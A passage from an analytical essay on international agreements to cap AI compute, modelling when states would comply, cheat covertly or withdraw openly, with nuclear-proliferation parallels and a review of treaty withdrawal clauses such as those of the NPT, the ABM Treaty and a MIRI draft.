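The window falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9, the last date at which the countries could review the agreement and still find it worth keeping. By month 24, monitors could still deter cheating, but cooperation would be worth only 0.70 after the countries paid them. A race is worth 1.0, so both countries would refuse to keep the agreement. Gan calls this the agreement's clock.

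If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains worthwhile until month 31.8. After that, the planned 36-month pause ends before a cheat could catch up, and the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. Cooperation also stops being worthwhile sooner if the leader takes time to restart after a finding. A one-month delay moves that date from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9.

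The countries could also make cooperation more valuable by verifying that the follower did as much safety research as the leader. That might lower the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which would raise C to 2.6 and extend the last date to month 25.5.

### When the rivals are nearly equal

The 12-month window depends on the follower having few chips and copying most of what it knows. If it had as many chips as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough for an agreement to start, but by Gan's formulas the agreement would last only about five months.

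If the two countries also have equally capable AI, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead at once, so the window has to mean something else. Gan asks how large a lead the cheat needs before it becomes decisive. Suppose it needs as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months. After d months of pause, the window is then

12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months.

This is 12 months at the start, falls to about 7 after a year, and reaches the critical value of 6.89 in month 12.4. If a six-month lead is decisive, no agreement is worthwhile even at the start, but if only an 18-month lead is decisive, the agreement can last until month 22.8.

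Plan A would move the United States and China towards this harder case by publishing algorithms and spreading chips more evenly. That may make a treaty easier to accept, but it would leave less time to respond to a violation.

On the other hand, Gan probably assumes chip growth that is too fast for the pause he has in mind, from 2035 to 2040. Plan A's growth rates for those years, as Forethought quotes them, imply that chips would double only every one to three years. With those rates and a 12-month decisive lead, the formula for equal rivals moves the last date from month 12.4 to between months 22 and 60. The slowest growth would let the agreement last for almost the whole five-year pause. There would still be a last date, but limiting the number of new chips could delay it a great deal.

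The clock also requires the cheat's computing power to grow. This is a reasonable assumption for a state that secretly uses its declared chips, since their number rises throughout the pause. A covert project with a fixed stock of hidden chips gains nothing from new declared ones, so they would not shorten its catch-up time.

### Why leaving openly looks worse

Gan doesn't model an open exit, but his payoffs imply how one would turn out. A state that announces its departure alerts its rival immediately. The rival then prefers to restart, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The departing state therefore gets about R, or 1.0, with perhaps a little more for any head start while its rival reorganises. That is less than the 1.64 that complying is worth at the start of the pause, even after paying for monitoring.

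Under these assumptions, a state is tempted to violate a working agreement only if it can do so secretly, because it can reach 3.2 only if its rival doesn't respond in time. The advantage of complying over leaving shrinks to 0.04 by month 18. After month 18.9, each country would rather race than pay for the monitoring it needs, so the agreement would probably end openly. A government may also have reasons to leave that these four numbers omit, such as a belief that its rival could not or would not respond.

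### How much depends on the payoffs

Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives survival and control, so other values are worth trying. The required chance of detection is (T − C) ÷ (T − R). If sole control is worth 8 instead of 4, the payoffs become C = 4.3, T = 6.4 and R = 2.2, and the required chance rises from 32% to 50%. The critical window lengthens to 8.9 months, so the agreement lasts about 11 months instead of 19. Even if control were worth far more, the required chance would not exceed 70% as long as the risks of catastrophe stayed the same.

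Nobody gains by cheating if control is worth less than 2, because T is then lower than C. The same is true if control is worth 4 but a country that advances alone runs more than a 34% risk of catastrophe, instead of 20%.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both governments regard a catastrophe as bad enough, each prefers to pause as long as the other does. Neither then gains anything by cheating secretly, but they must trust each other enough to start pausing. When the two states are close rivals and fear catastrophe less, both race. If one has a clear lead, it may pause while the other, with less to lose, tries to overtake it.

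Roussel and colleagues cite polls and expert statements as signs of growing fear of uncontrolled AI, which would make a pause easier. But a treaty's designers cannot observe a rival government's real payoffs, and a government that privately thinks the risk is small has a strong incentive to sound worried. The designers would be wise to plan for the prisoner's dilemma even if they hope for something better.

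### What happens after the cheat is discovered

Gan's model assumes that a timely finding fully restores the contested race, so the cheating state keeps none of its lead. It also assumes that findings are always true and public, so monitors never accuse an innocent state. The first assumption lowers the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. If the cheating state kept enough of its lead to have a payoff of 2.0 after discovery instead of 1.0, the required chance would rise from 32% to 58%. If its payoff after discovery were 2.5 or more, even certain detection would not deter it.

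In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) include this lasting advantage in a model of two competing companies, which they think might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the most capable deployed AI gets ahead of it. The companies can limit themselves to the pace of safety research, but each sees what its rival has developed only after a fixed delay. If safety research advances at half the full speed of AI development, a company that develops AI at full speed during a six-month delay gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work, which its rival never makes up.

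They find that at low levels of risk, no amount of transparency keeps both companies to the safe pace. At intermediate levels, restraint lasts only if the delay is below a certain threshold. At high levels, restraint can last with any delay, because neither company gains by racing ahead of a rival that keeps to the safe pace. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) likewise judges an agreement's stability by how much the first defector improves its chance of winning the race. By that standard, a treaty that keeps a cheat's lead small can be stable even if detection is imperfect.

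Deterrence also fails if the compliant leader would not restart. In the example it would, but the example assumes a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race, while Gan's own simulation produces a risk of 80% for a race from the start of the pause. At 80%, racing would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2 and waiting would be worth at least zero, so the leader would rather let the follower go ahead. If the follower knows this, no amount of monitoring will deter it.

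An agreement that relies on the threat of restarting a race works only while the race is dangerous enough that countries want to avoid it, but safe enough that the threat is believable. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. At the usual monitoring cost, the agreement works only from then until month 10.4. In a much safer world, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement is worth its cost for only about three days. At half the monitoring cost, it lasts 5.3 months.

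Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that deterrence could buy time for cooperation but could also create enough hostility to undermine it.

Even with adequate monitoring and a believable threat, cooperation is only one possible outcome, because racing is still each country's best choice if it expects the other to race. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models companies that each decide when to stop development for good and learn only after a random delay that a rival has stopped. If detection is slow enough, both may race until disaster strikes. Faster detection doesn't always help. If the companies only partly trust each other to be rational, a modest improvement can lead each to keep going until it sees the other stop. Detection has to become faster still before both are willing to stop immediately.

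### Is a temporary lead decisive?

The 12-month window assumes that the leader loses its strategic position when the follower overtakes it, but in Gan's simulation the follower's lead is temporary. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower passes the leader's frozen AI after a year. It then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace at the same level of capability. The leader restarts on schedule, and in month 39.6 it is still the first to build AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field.

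Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because the follower can use its more capable AI to gain a military advantage before the leader recovers. If only finishing first matters, this follower has little reason to cheat. A near-equal rival might hold its lead, so the result is reassuring only about a follower that is well behind.

The simulation assumes that the secret programme runs at the follower's full normal effort. That would be hard to conceal, so hidden work may also be slower than simulated. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter extends its catch-up time in the model only from 12 months to 13.5, since most of its early progress comes from copying. But the model assumes that copying requires no chips, whereas a real covert project would need computing power to turn copied methods into a working system. The 12-month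 estimate is therefore probably too short for a project with few hidden chips.

The window could be far too long for a state that secretly switches its declared data centres to AI research late in a pause. Davidson, writing for Forethought, thinks a secret intelligence explosion under Plan A might produce superintelligence within a week. If the window were a week, deterrence would require about 1.7 findings a month, roughly 30 times as much monitoring as either country in the example would pay for.

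## Which route would a government choose?

A government bound by a compute cap can comply, cheat in secret or openly leave the agreement. Better monitoring makes cheating less attractive, but a government that gives up cheating may leave instead of complying. A government's choice depends on how its rivals would react, how badly it needs foreign chips and how much it fears the AI it could build. Analysts disagree sharply about whether China would sign a cap in good faith, and the same question arises about the United States.

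### A choice between three options

Suppose that a government values compliance at 10, cheating that nobody discovers at 16, cheating that others discover at 2, and an open exit at 6. These values are invented, and only the gaps between them matter. If p is the chance of discovery, cheating is worth on average

16 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 16 − 14p.

This is more than 10 only if p is below 6 ÷ 14, or about 43%. Leaving is worth less than complying, so the government has no reason to consider it.

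Now suppose an open exit is worth 11, perhaps because rivals have become slow to respond. Compliance is then never the best choice, however good the monitors are. The government cheats if 16 − 14p is more than 11, which is true when p is below 5 ÷ 14, or about 36%, and otherwise it leaves.

| Chance of discovery | Average value of cheating | Best choice if exit is worth 6 | Best choice if exit is worth 11 |
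|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.2 | Cheat | Cheat |
| 40% | 10.4 | Cheat | Leave |
| 60% | 7.6 | Comply | Leave |

If monitors raise the chance of discovery from 20% to 60%, a government that values exit at 6 starts to comply, while one that values it at 11 leaves the agreement. Penalties for leaving can also backfire. If the chance of discovery is 40% and sanctions cut the value of exit from 11 to 6, the government stays in the agreement but cheats.

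Closing one route diverts a government to the other only if it prefers the other route to compliance. Strict monitoring therefore won't drive out a member that would rather comply than leave. If a member would rather leave, it would have violated the cap anyway, and monitoring only makes it do so openly instead of secretly. That may still be an improvement, because the other members then know about the violation.

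The example also assumes that a state caught cheating ends up worse off than one that left openly. If both outcomes were worth 6, cheating would yield either 16 or 6, so it would beat leaving unless discovery was certain. It would also beat complying if the chance of discovery was below 60%. Members who want an unhappy government to leave openly therefore have to treat states caught cheating more harshly than states that withdraw.

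### What changes the values

The value of undetected cheating depends on how many chips a government can hide and what it can do with them. A hidden stock of less than 1% of the world's chips may not be worth 16 at first. If it is worth 12, cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of discovery is below 20%. But the stock may be worth more later, because hidden chips become more potent as algorithms improve, at least if their owner has access to the best algorithms. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks this could limit how long an agreement lasts when its members expect each other to race in any way monitors can't detect.

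Leaks affect the chance of discovery. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, a critic who would rather dismantle the chip industry put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70%. A chance that high would be enough to stop cheating in both versions of the example, but the figure is one person's guess about a world in which governments have already destroyed their own chip industries. The chance also varies by country, since a government that controls its press and courts has less to fear from leaks by its own staff. Foreign spies may still find the project.

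How quickly rivals respond affects how much a government gains by leaving openly or by cheating and getting caught. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* accepts that an agreement based on verification may look unstable, since members could defect suddenly, but argues that the first to defect may also gain less. That is plausible if the others can restart just as quickly. If they would spend months arguing about what to do, a government would gain much more by leaving openly.

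Reputation matters most to a government that wants something else from the treaty's other members, such as trade or military cooperation. If they catch it cheating, it has shown that it can't be trusted to keep agreements, but if it withdraws under the treaty's own terms, it can say that it kept its word.

Dependence on foreign chips makes both violations less attractive, because suppliers can cut off a state if it leaves the agreement or they catch it cheating. China still depends on foreign technology for the most advanced chips, but that may not last. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites estimates that Western control of such chokepoints has a half-life of five to ten years. If those estimates are right, leaving could become much more attractive to China during a ten-year agreement, even if nothing else changed.

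Fear of the AI itself makes undetected cheating less valuable to the government. If the government thinks an undetected project has a 25% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves it with nothing, undetected cheating is worth 12 instead of 16, and a 20% chance of discovery is enough to deter it. If the government puts the chance of disaster at 37.5%, undetected cheating is worth 10, and the government has no reason to cheat even with no chance of discovery.

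Compliance isn't perfectly safe either. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him, Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A. Compliance is also worth 10 only if the government believes that its rival is complying. If it suspects the rival of running a secret project, compliance might be worth only 5. Leaving, which is worth 6, would then be better, and cheating would be better still unless the chance of discovery was above 71%. Suspicion is enough for a government to reason this way, so monitors have to reassure honest members as well as catch dishonest ones.

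### How states have sought nuclear weapons

No state has faced this choice over computing power, but some have faced a similar one over nuclear weapons. In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017), Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, argued that how a state pursues the bomb affects its chance of getting one. He developed the idea in his 2022 book *Seeking the Bomb*. MIT News reports that, by his count, at least 29 states have made some effort towards nuclear weapons, 19 have tried to build them and 10 have succeeded. He distinguishes four strategies for pursuing them.

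| Strategy | What the state does | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinting | Builds the bomb as fast as it can, with little fear of outside interference | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India | All six succeeded |
| Sheltered pursuit | Builds it while a major power protects it or looks away | Israel, Pakistan, North Korea | All three succeeded |
| Hiding | Builds it in secret | South Africa, Iraq, Libya, Syria | One of ten succeeded (South Africa) |
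| Hedging | Develops the means to build it later, but stops short | Japan, West Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Argentina, Brazil | No bomb, by choice |

*Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw, 2022), a review of Narang's book, describes the series of yes-or-no questions he uses to explain these choices. A state hedges if it faces no acute threat or has a formal security guarantee from a great power. A threatened state with no guarantee also hedges if its politicians can't agree that they want a bomb. If they do agree and outsiders can't stop the state, it sprints. If outsiders can stop it, it looks for a protector, and if it finds none, it hides.

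Leaders may still try hiding despite its terrible record. According to Narang, they often calculate that if they are discovered, they will lose the programme but stay in power. Israel bombed a secret Syrian reactor in 2007 when, in his view, it was within weeks of completion, and President Bashar al-Assad stayed in power for another 17 years. In the example, if being discovered is worth 8 to a leader rather than 2, monitors need a 75% chance of catching him to deter him, up from 43%.

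One success among ten hiders is weak evidence of how often hiding works. Even if the ten were a random sample of similar, independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from 0.3% to 45%. They aren't a random sample, since states hide because outsiders could stop them, while sprinters are major powers that outsiders could not stop. The contrast between six successes in six sprints and one in ten hidden attempts therefore reflects the strength of the states at least as much as the merits of the two routes. The count may also miss states that worked in secret, gave up and never told anyone.

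Treaties played little part in most of the successes. Five of the six sprinters tested their first bombs before the NPT existed, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it. South Africa joined only in 1991, after dismantling its weapons. Only one of the ten successful states, North Korea, was a member while it pursued the bomb, so the other nine are poor evidence of how a member would fare.

Narang's model places more than 85% of the historical cases in the right category. But Switzer (2024), in *Seeking The Bomb*, a review of the same book, calls it a heuristic rather than a testable statistical model. He objects that a state already wants the bomb because of its enemies, so it is circular to begin by asking whether the state is under threat. He also thinks it matters whether a state believes its protector, not whether the two have signed a pact. Shaw adds that Narang leaves out states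 that never seriously considered a bomb, so the theory can't explain why most of the world has done without one.

Narang offers treaty designers a reason why strong states might hide. Switzer notes that only major powers can sprint, and the United States and China are the obvious candidates to sprint with AI. Under Plan A, though, each could destroy the other's data centres. In Narang's scheme, that kind of vulnerability turns a determined state from sprinting to hiding, unless it has a protector. A more effective threat against an open race therefore gives a government that still wants forbidden AI more reason to build it in secret.

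Hedging may be the most likely behaviour under a cap. A state can hedge without breaking any rule by keeping its chips running, training its engineers and planning what it would do if the agreement ended. These preparations make leaving more valuable. Japan has made clear to the United States that it would seek nuclear weapons without an American guarantee, and a former Japanese defence minister described the country's civilian nuclear programme as a latent deterrent. A cap that allows large declared stocks of chips gives every member with such a stock a similar option.

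### Would China cheat?

The AI Futures Project argues in Plan A that a covert project can win only if it stays hidden and progresses fast enough. Plan A puts the chance of both at less than 10% in its scenario and concludes that China would have no good reason to try.

That conclusion needs a further assumption about detection. A project can fail by being too slow, and if nobody finds it, the government has lost little more than some chips. In the example, undetected success leaves a government 6 better off than compliance, and discovery leaves it 8 worse off. If an undiscovered failure leaves it roughly where compliance would have, a 10% chance of success is worth taking whenever the chance of discovery is below 7.5%. Over a decade-long project, the chance of discovery is probably much higher than that, so the AI Futures Project may well be right. But it would be right because of the monitoring,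 since a small chance of victory isn't enough by itself to support the conclusion.

One reader replied that slowing America could be a goal in itself. If so, China would benefit from signing Plan A and running a covert project even if the project produced nothing. Dodge and Hochberg similarly argue that China wants arms control for AI partly because it is behind, so slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up would give it a net advantage.

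This is a good explanation of why China might sign, but a weaker one of why it would then cheat. China would also get a slower America by complying, and would lose that benefit if it were caught cheating. Suppose the slowdown adds 3 to the value of compliance and 3 to the value of undetected cheating. The chance of discovery needed to deter cheating then falls from 43% to 35%, because China has more to lose. The slowdown strengthens the motive to cheat only if it makes the covert project itself much more valuable, for instance by making the leader easier to overtake. If it adds 6 to the value of undetected cheating and still only 3 to the value of compliance, the required chance rises to 45%.

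According to Astral Codex Ten, China's position gives it a reason to want the deal, since an enforced tie is better than losing. Plan A also doesn't rely on Chinese honesty, and was meant to benefit each side even if the other cheated as hard as it could. Another reader described the plan less kindly, as the United States giving up some of its lead in exchange for several years of safety research, knowing that China would cheat in small ways and eventually leave. On that view, some cheating is an expected drawback of the agreement and not proof that it has failed.

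### Is fear enough?

The critic who favoured dismantling the chip industry expected little cheating for a different reason. He thought that in a world with enough political will for either plan, the United States and China would probably both be too afraid of AI to want a covert project. Another participant answered that each country can always gain power by building AI slightly beyond what would be best for both, and that if they thought AI was very dangerous, they would agree on a lower cap and then break that one. The critic replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when they could gain by breaking it. The other participant accepted that this was possible but said it was a separate reason from fear.

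"Always" is too strong, since a high enough risk of disaster makes cheating not worthwhile even without monitors. Gan and Roussel and colleagues reach similar results in their models. But the point about lower caps is a good one, because a cautious cap sits well below the level that anyone thinks is dangerous. A government could exceed it modestly and reasonably expect to survive. The MIRI draft's limit is below the compute that leading models used in mid-2025, so fear of superintelligence wouldn't stop a government from secretly training a model as large as those companies had already released.

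Holding back alone also takes more fear than holding back together with a rival. A participant in the same discussion imagined that researchers had found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, and that both governments knew the method and could use it secretly. The agreement would then survive only if each government refused to use the method while knowing that the other might. He thought this was possible but would require much more conviction than a deal in which each could check on the other.

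The governments may not have that conviction. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that states willing to negotiate a limit would regard AI as comparable in danger to nuclear war in the 1960s. It notes that leading AI figures from both countries signed a 2023 statement making a similar comparison. However, those signatures are not government policy, and a state might negotiate for other reasons, such as slowing a rival. The 1960s precedent isn't very reassuring either, since the Soviet Union greatly expanded its arsenal despite fearing nuclear war.

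More recently, in September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting. But in the July discussion of Plan A, one of its defenders said that Chinese leaders, much like the American government, seemed to see AI only as an important economic and military technology. A government with that view has little reason to hold back out of fear.

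China may also have less reason to want a secret superintelligence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly any mental task. Chan (2026) described an approach that covers everything from chips to applications. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' choices to both government priorities and constraints on the industry. If that remains true, undetected cheating is worth less to Beijing than American strategists assume. But China set its priorities while it was behind and short of chips, and they could change if an agreement stopped the United States from advancing.

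The choice may depend on the interests of China's leaders rather than those of the country as a whole. One critic complained that Plan A explains why the deal would be good for China but not why it would be good for Xi Jinping and his inner circle. In the critic's view, ordinary people would become much richer, while the leaders would lose power both in absolute terms and relative to their citizens. Someone replied that without the deal these leaders would probably lose the race to the United States, which could put them in greater danger of losing power or even their lives. That gives them a reason to prefer the deal to an open race, but not to prefer honest compliance to a small secret project that might protect them if the deal collapsed.

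### The case that China would sign in bad faith

Dodge and Hochberg go further than Plan A's other critics and say outright that Beijing "intends to cheat". Dodge is at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They think American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed it. They compare this with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States to deny China advanced chips and move as fast as possible.

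Their evidence about China's intentions is indirect. They cite its record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, along with chip smuggling and a cyber-espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. This is a good reason to distrust unverified promises, but it doesn't show what China would do under an agreement with inspectors and serious penalties. A government that breaks trade rules with few consequences might behave differently if a violation restarted a race it expected to lose.

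The Treaty of Versailles is a better argument for enforcement than against treaties. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say the other powers knew that Germany was violating the terms but lacked the will to respond. Members of a compute cap would have the same problem if they caught a violation but decided that responding was too expensive or dangerous.

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that inspectors can't verify limits on AI, because the same model can write a legal brief and design proteins. This is a serious objection to a treaty on how states use AI, but a compute cap mostly avoids it by limiting how much computation goes into training. They add that computing time isn't suited to inspections or ceilings either, yet their alternative depends on strict controls over chips and cloud services, including chips already in circulation. They admit that current enforcement has gaps. Their position is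 consistent, since export controls can tolerate more gaps than a treaty can. But those controls would need much of the same tracking as a compute cap, without China's cooperation.

### Why China might distrust the United States

The claim that American institutions rule out cheating applies to secret violations. Courts, journalists and employees who talk would make a large covert project hard to run, but they would do much less to stop a president from leaving the agreement. The United States abandoned the JCPOA while its own intelligence services judged that Iran was complying. Narang had regarded that deal as a rare success in moving a state back from hiding to hedging. In a passage that Shaw quotes, he names American domestic politics as the biggest threat to it. Chinese officials could also read Dodge and Hochberg's advice as evidence that influential Americans would rather win the race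 than stop it.

The balance of power also makes the United States more likely to leave a cap and China more likely to hide something if both governments become unhappy with it, even if they are equally honest. In Plan A's scenario, the United States starts with ten times as many chips as China, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that American models are about seven months ahead. China would probably lose an open race, so racing is worth more to the United States. China would therefore want assurances against an American exit, while the United States would care most about finding hidden Chinese chips. The difference would shrink if China caught up in chips, because an open race would then be a real option for both.

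## How do withdrawal clauses change the choice?

A notice period gives the other treaty members time to respond to a lawful withdrawal, which makes an open race less rewarding. But a long notice period also means that a government that leaves lawfully must wait longer to get a forbidden model, so one in a hurry may prefer to cheat in secret or ignore the clause. Whether a long notice period does more good than harm depends largely on how well monitors can catch secret cheating.

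### "Extraordinary events"

Bunn and Timerbaev, who both helped negotiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), trace the standard exit clause to the 1963 test ban in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005). Britain and the United States wanted to list specific grounds for leaving, such as a violation by another party or a nuclear test by a country outside the treaty. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, opposed any wording that hinted at China, which was outside the treaty and close to its first nuclear test. He also held that any state could drop obligations that had become contrary to its supreme interests. The compromise let a party leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised those interests.

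Later negotiators copied this wording but attached different conditions to it. The table compares the NPT, as printed in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, with two agreements between rival powers, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 and the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues. The ABM Treaty kept the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against long-range missiles.

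| Agreement | Notice | Who receives it | Statement of reasons? | Other duties before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | All parties and the UN Security Council | Yes | None in the clause |
| ABM Treaty | 6 months | The other party | Yes | None in the clause |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | The agreement's technical body | No | Give up or disable large chip clusters and chip-making equipment |

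In all three, the departing state decides for itself whether events are extraordinary enough. Bunn and Timerbaev argue that the NPT's negotiators wanted a stricter test. The negotiators added the requirement to notify the Security Council and give reasons so that the Council and the other parties could judge whether those reasons were adequate. Egypt's delegation agreed at the time that withdrawal should not be a matter of absolute discretion. But by 2005 the United States was claiming that NPT members had a sovereign right to leave, apparently for any reason.

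Bunn and Timerbaev may well be right about the history, but that would make little difference to a compute cap. The United States and China are both permanent members of the Security Council, and each would veto any attempt to stop its own withdrawal.

A statement of reasons is still useful because it gives the other members something to answer. If a government says it is leaving because it suspects a hidden data centre, its rival can open the building to inspectors before the notice period ends. The MIRI draft does not require reasons, so it lacks this benefit. A cap should also state that a notice lapses completely once a government revokes it. North Korea suspended its 1993 notice to leave the NPT one day before it took effect, then claimed in 2003 that it needed to give only one more day's notice.

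### When there is no clause, or somebody breaks the treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which states agreed in 1969, contains the default rules. The United States has never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. If a treaty has no exit clause, a party can leave only with the consent of all the others, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In those two cases the party must give at least twelve months' notice. (The JCPOA was a political commitment and not a treaty, so these rules did not restrain the United States in 2018.)

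Leaving out an exit clause doesn't reliably prevent withdrawal, because a government could argue that a treaty on such a vital security matter implies a right to leave. Negotiators who want to rule out withdrawal would have to prohibit it in the text.

A party can also try to leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but it must show that the parties didn't foresee the change, that the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and that the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Lennart Finke, the ETH Zürich researcher who wrote *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks this might apply if a country outside a compute cap gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. That seems doubtful, because Finke and the MIRI researchers both plan for such a country, and negotiators would almost certainly foresee it too. A government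 also can't rely on a change that its own violation caused, so it couldn't secretly train a powerful model and then argue that the model released it from the cap.

The rules on material breach give the other members more options. A member commits a material breach if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose or repudiates the treaty in a way the law of treaties doesn't allow. Training far above a compute cap would probably qualify, as would leaving without serving the notice period. In a two-party treaty, the other party may then suspend or end the treaty. When there are more parties, the others can do this by unanimous agreement, and any one of them can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. A compute cap fits this last condition well because each member limits its training on the understanding that the others are doing the same.

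Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a member that wants to suspend its obligations must normally notify the others and wait at least three months for objections. The wait can be shorter in cases of "special urgency", which the convention doesn't define. If another party objects, the parties have to seek a settlement. Three months is far too long when a state can break the cap with its declared chips in days. But a treaty's own provisions on breach take priority, so negotiators can agree on a faster procedure. The MIRI draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it.

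A lawful withdrawal is not a breach, so it doesn't by itself release the members who remain. Suppose China withdrew from a cap with fifty members. The United States would still owe its compliance to the other forty-eight until its own notice period ended. If it gave notice on the same day as China, both would be free at the same time, but if it spent two months hoping China would change its mind, China would have a two-month head start.

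Withdrawing from the treaty doesn't erase earlier violations. Withdrawal ends a state's obligations only from the date it takes effect, and rights and obligations that arose before then survive. A government that trained a forbidden model in March and gave notice in April has still broken the treaty. The other members could still demand a remedy after it left, and could cite the violation to justify sanctions. But they might be unable to recover every copy of the model.

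### Finke's case for four months

Finke's July 2026 paper is the most direct attempt so far to choose a notice period for a compute cap. It assumes that China and the NATO countries have joined, that some less capable countries have not, and that members can't switch off one another's chips. In the scenario Finke considers representative, a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that country.

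The notice period therefore has to be shorter than the time it takes to build the data centre. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, and the fastest completed construction of a frontier data centre took around four months. Finke chooses four months. This is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied with Allison Nau. It is less unusual in arms control, where the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the New START treaty on nuclear arsenals all have notice periods of three months.

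Even in Finke's scenario, four months' notice may be slightly too long. Suppose the members need a month to notice the construction and decide to leave. If the outsider matches the fastest build so far, its data centre will open a month before they are free to respond. To avoid this, the notice period would have to be three months. But if construction takes 12 months, four months' notice leaves plenty of time.

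The larger difficulty is that some members already have their chips. In Plan A's scenario, China starts with declared data centres that could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 43 hours. It would not need to build anything, so a four-month notice period would make up almost 99% of the time between announcing its withdrawal and finishing the model. The other members would want a long notice period. Negotiators can use construction times to estimate how long the notice can be before an outsider overtakes the members, but not how long it must be to protect the members from each other.

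If an outsider was catching up, the members could raise the cap together instead of leaving, because all the parties to a treaty can agree to suspend or change it at any time. The MIRI draft's emergency power to change thresholds for thirty days would allow this even sooner. Members would need an individual right to leave quickly only if they couldn't agree that the outsider was dangerous. That could happen, especially if one of them was helping the outsider, but it is a narrower case than the one Finke uses to set the period for every withdrawal.

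Finke wouldn't recommend a withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. He cites the controversial exits from the NPT and the ABM Treaty, and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. But a party could end the naval treaty by giving two years' notice, subject to a minimum term of about 14 years. By Finke's own account, several parties violated it, at least in spirit, before Japan gave notice. The treaty is therefore a poor argument for denying states a way to withdraw, although this history doesn't prove that the long commitment caused the violations.

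Finke's recommended agreement would also expire after five years unless the parties extended it for another two or agreed on conditions for relaxing the cap. An expiry date resembles a notice period that starts for everyone when the treaty begins. Finke points out that developers who expected no renewal could spend the last years preparing to race. A government that expected no renewal would have little reason to cheat or withdraw, because it could wait for the treaty to expire.

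### Why long notice can backfire

Suppose a state has 16 million declared H100e and 500,000 hidden ones, and wants to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP. At the speeds used earlier, the run would take about two days on the declared chips or 58 days on the hidden ones. If the state withdraws lawfully, it must wait out the notice period before starting the two-day run.

| Route | Days until the model is finished |
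|---|---|
| Open defiance | 2 |
| Hidden chips | 58 |
| Lawful exit with 1 month's notice | 32 |
| Lawful exit with 4 months' notice | 124 |
| Lawful exit with 12 months' notice | 367 |

If the other members need 90 days to agree on and carry out a response, such as restarting their own programmes or cutting off the state's supplies, they need at least 88 days' notice to be ready before the model is finished. But lawful exit is faster than the hidden project only if the notice period is shorter than 56 days, so no notice period can satisfy both conditions.

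The members could avoid this problem by responding faster. If they needed only 40 days, any notice period between 38 and 56 days would give them enough time and still keep lawful exit the quicker route. In general, they must be able to respond in less time than the hidden project needs. That would be impossible under a cap as low as the MIRI draft's, because the hidden chips could pass 10^24 FLOP in under an hour and a half. No practical notice period would make lawful exit as fast as that.

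The choice depends on the chance that monitors catch the hidden project, as well as on speed. In the last section's invented payoffs, undetected cheating was worth 16 and detected cheating 2. Suppose leaving is worth 11 without notice, 9 with four months' notice and 6 with twelve, because rivals use the time to prepare. The table gives the chance of discovery above which each of two governments would stop choosing to cheat. One is content with the agreement and values compliance at 10. The other suspects its rival of cheating and values compliance at only 5.

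| Notice | Value of leaving | Content government stops cheating above | Suspicious government stops cheating above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 36% (then leaves) | 36% (then leaves) |
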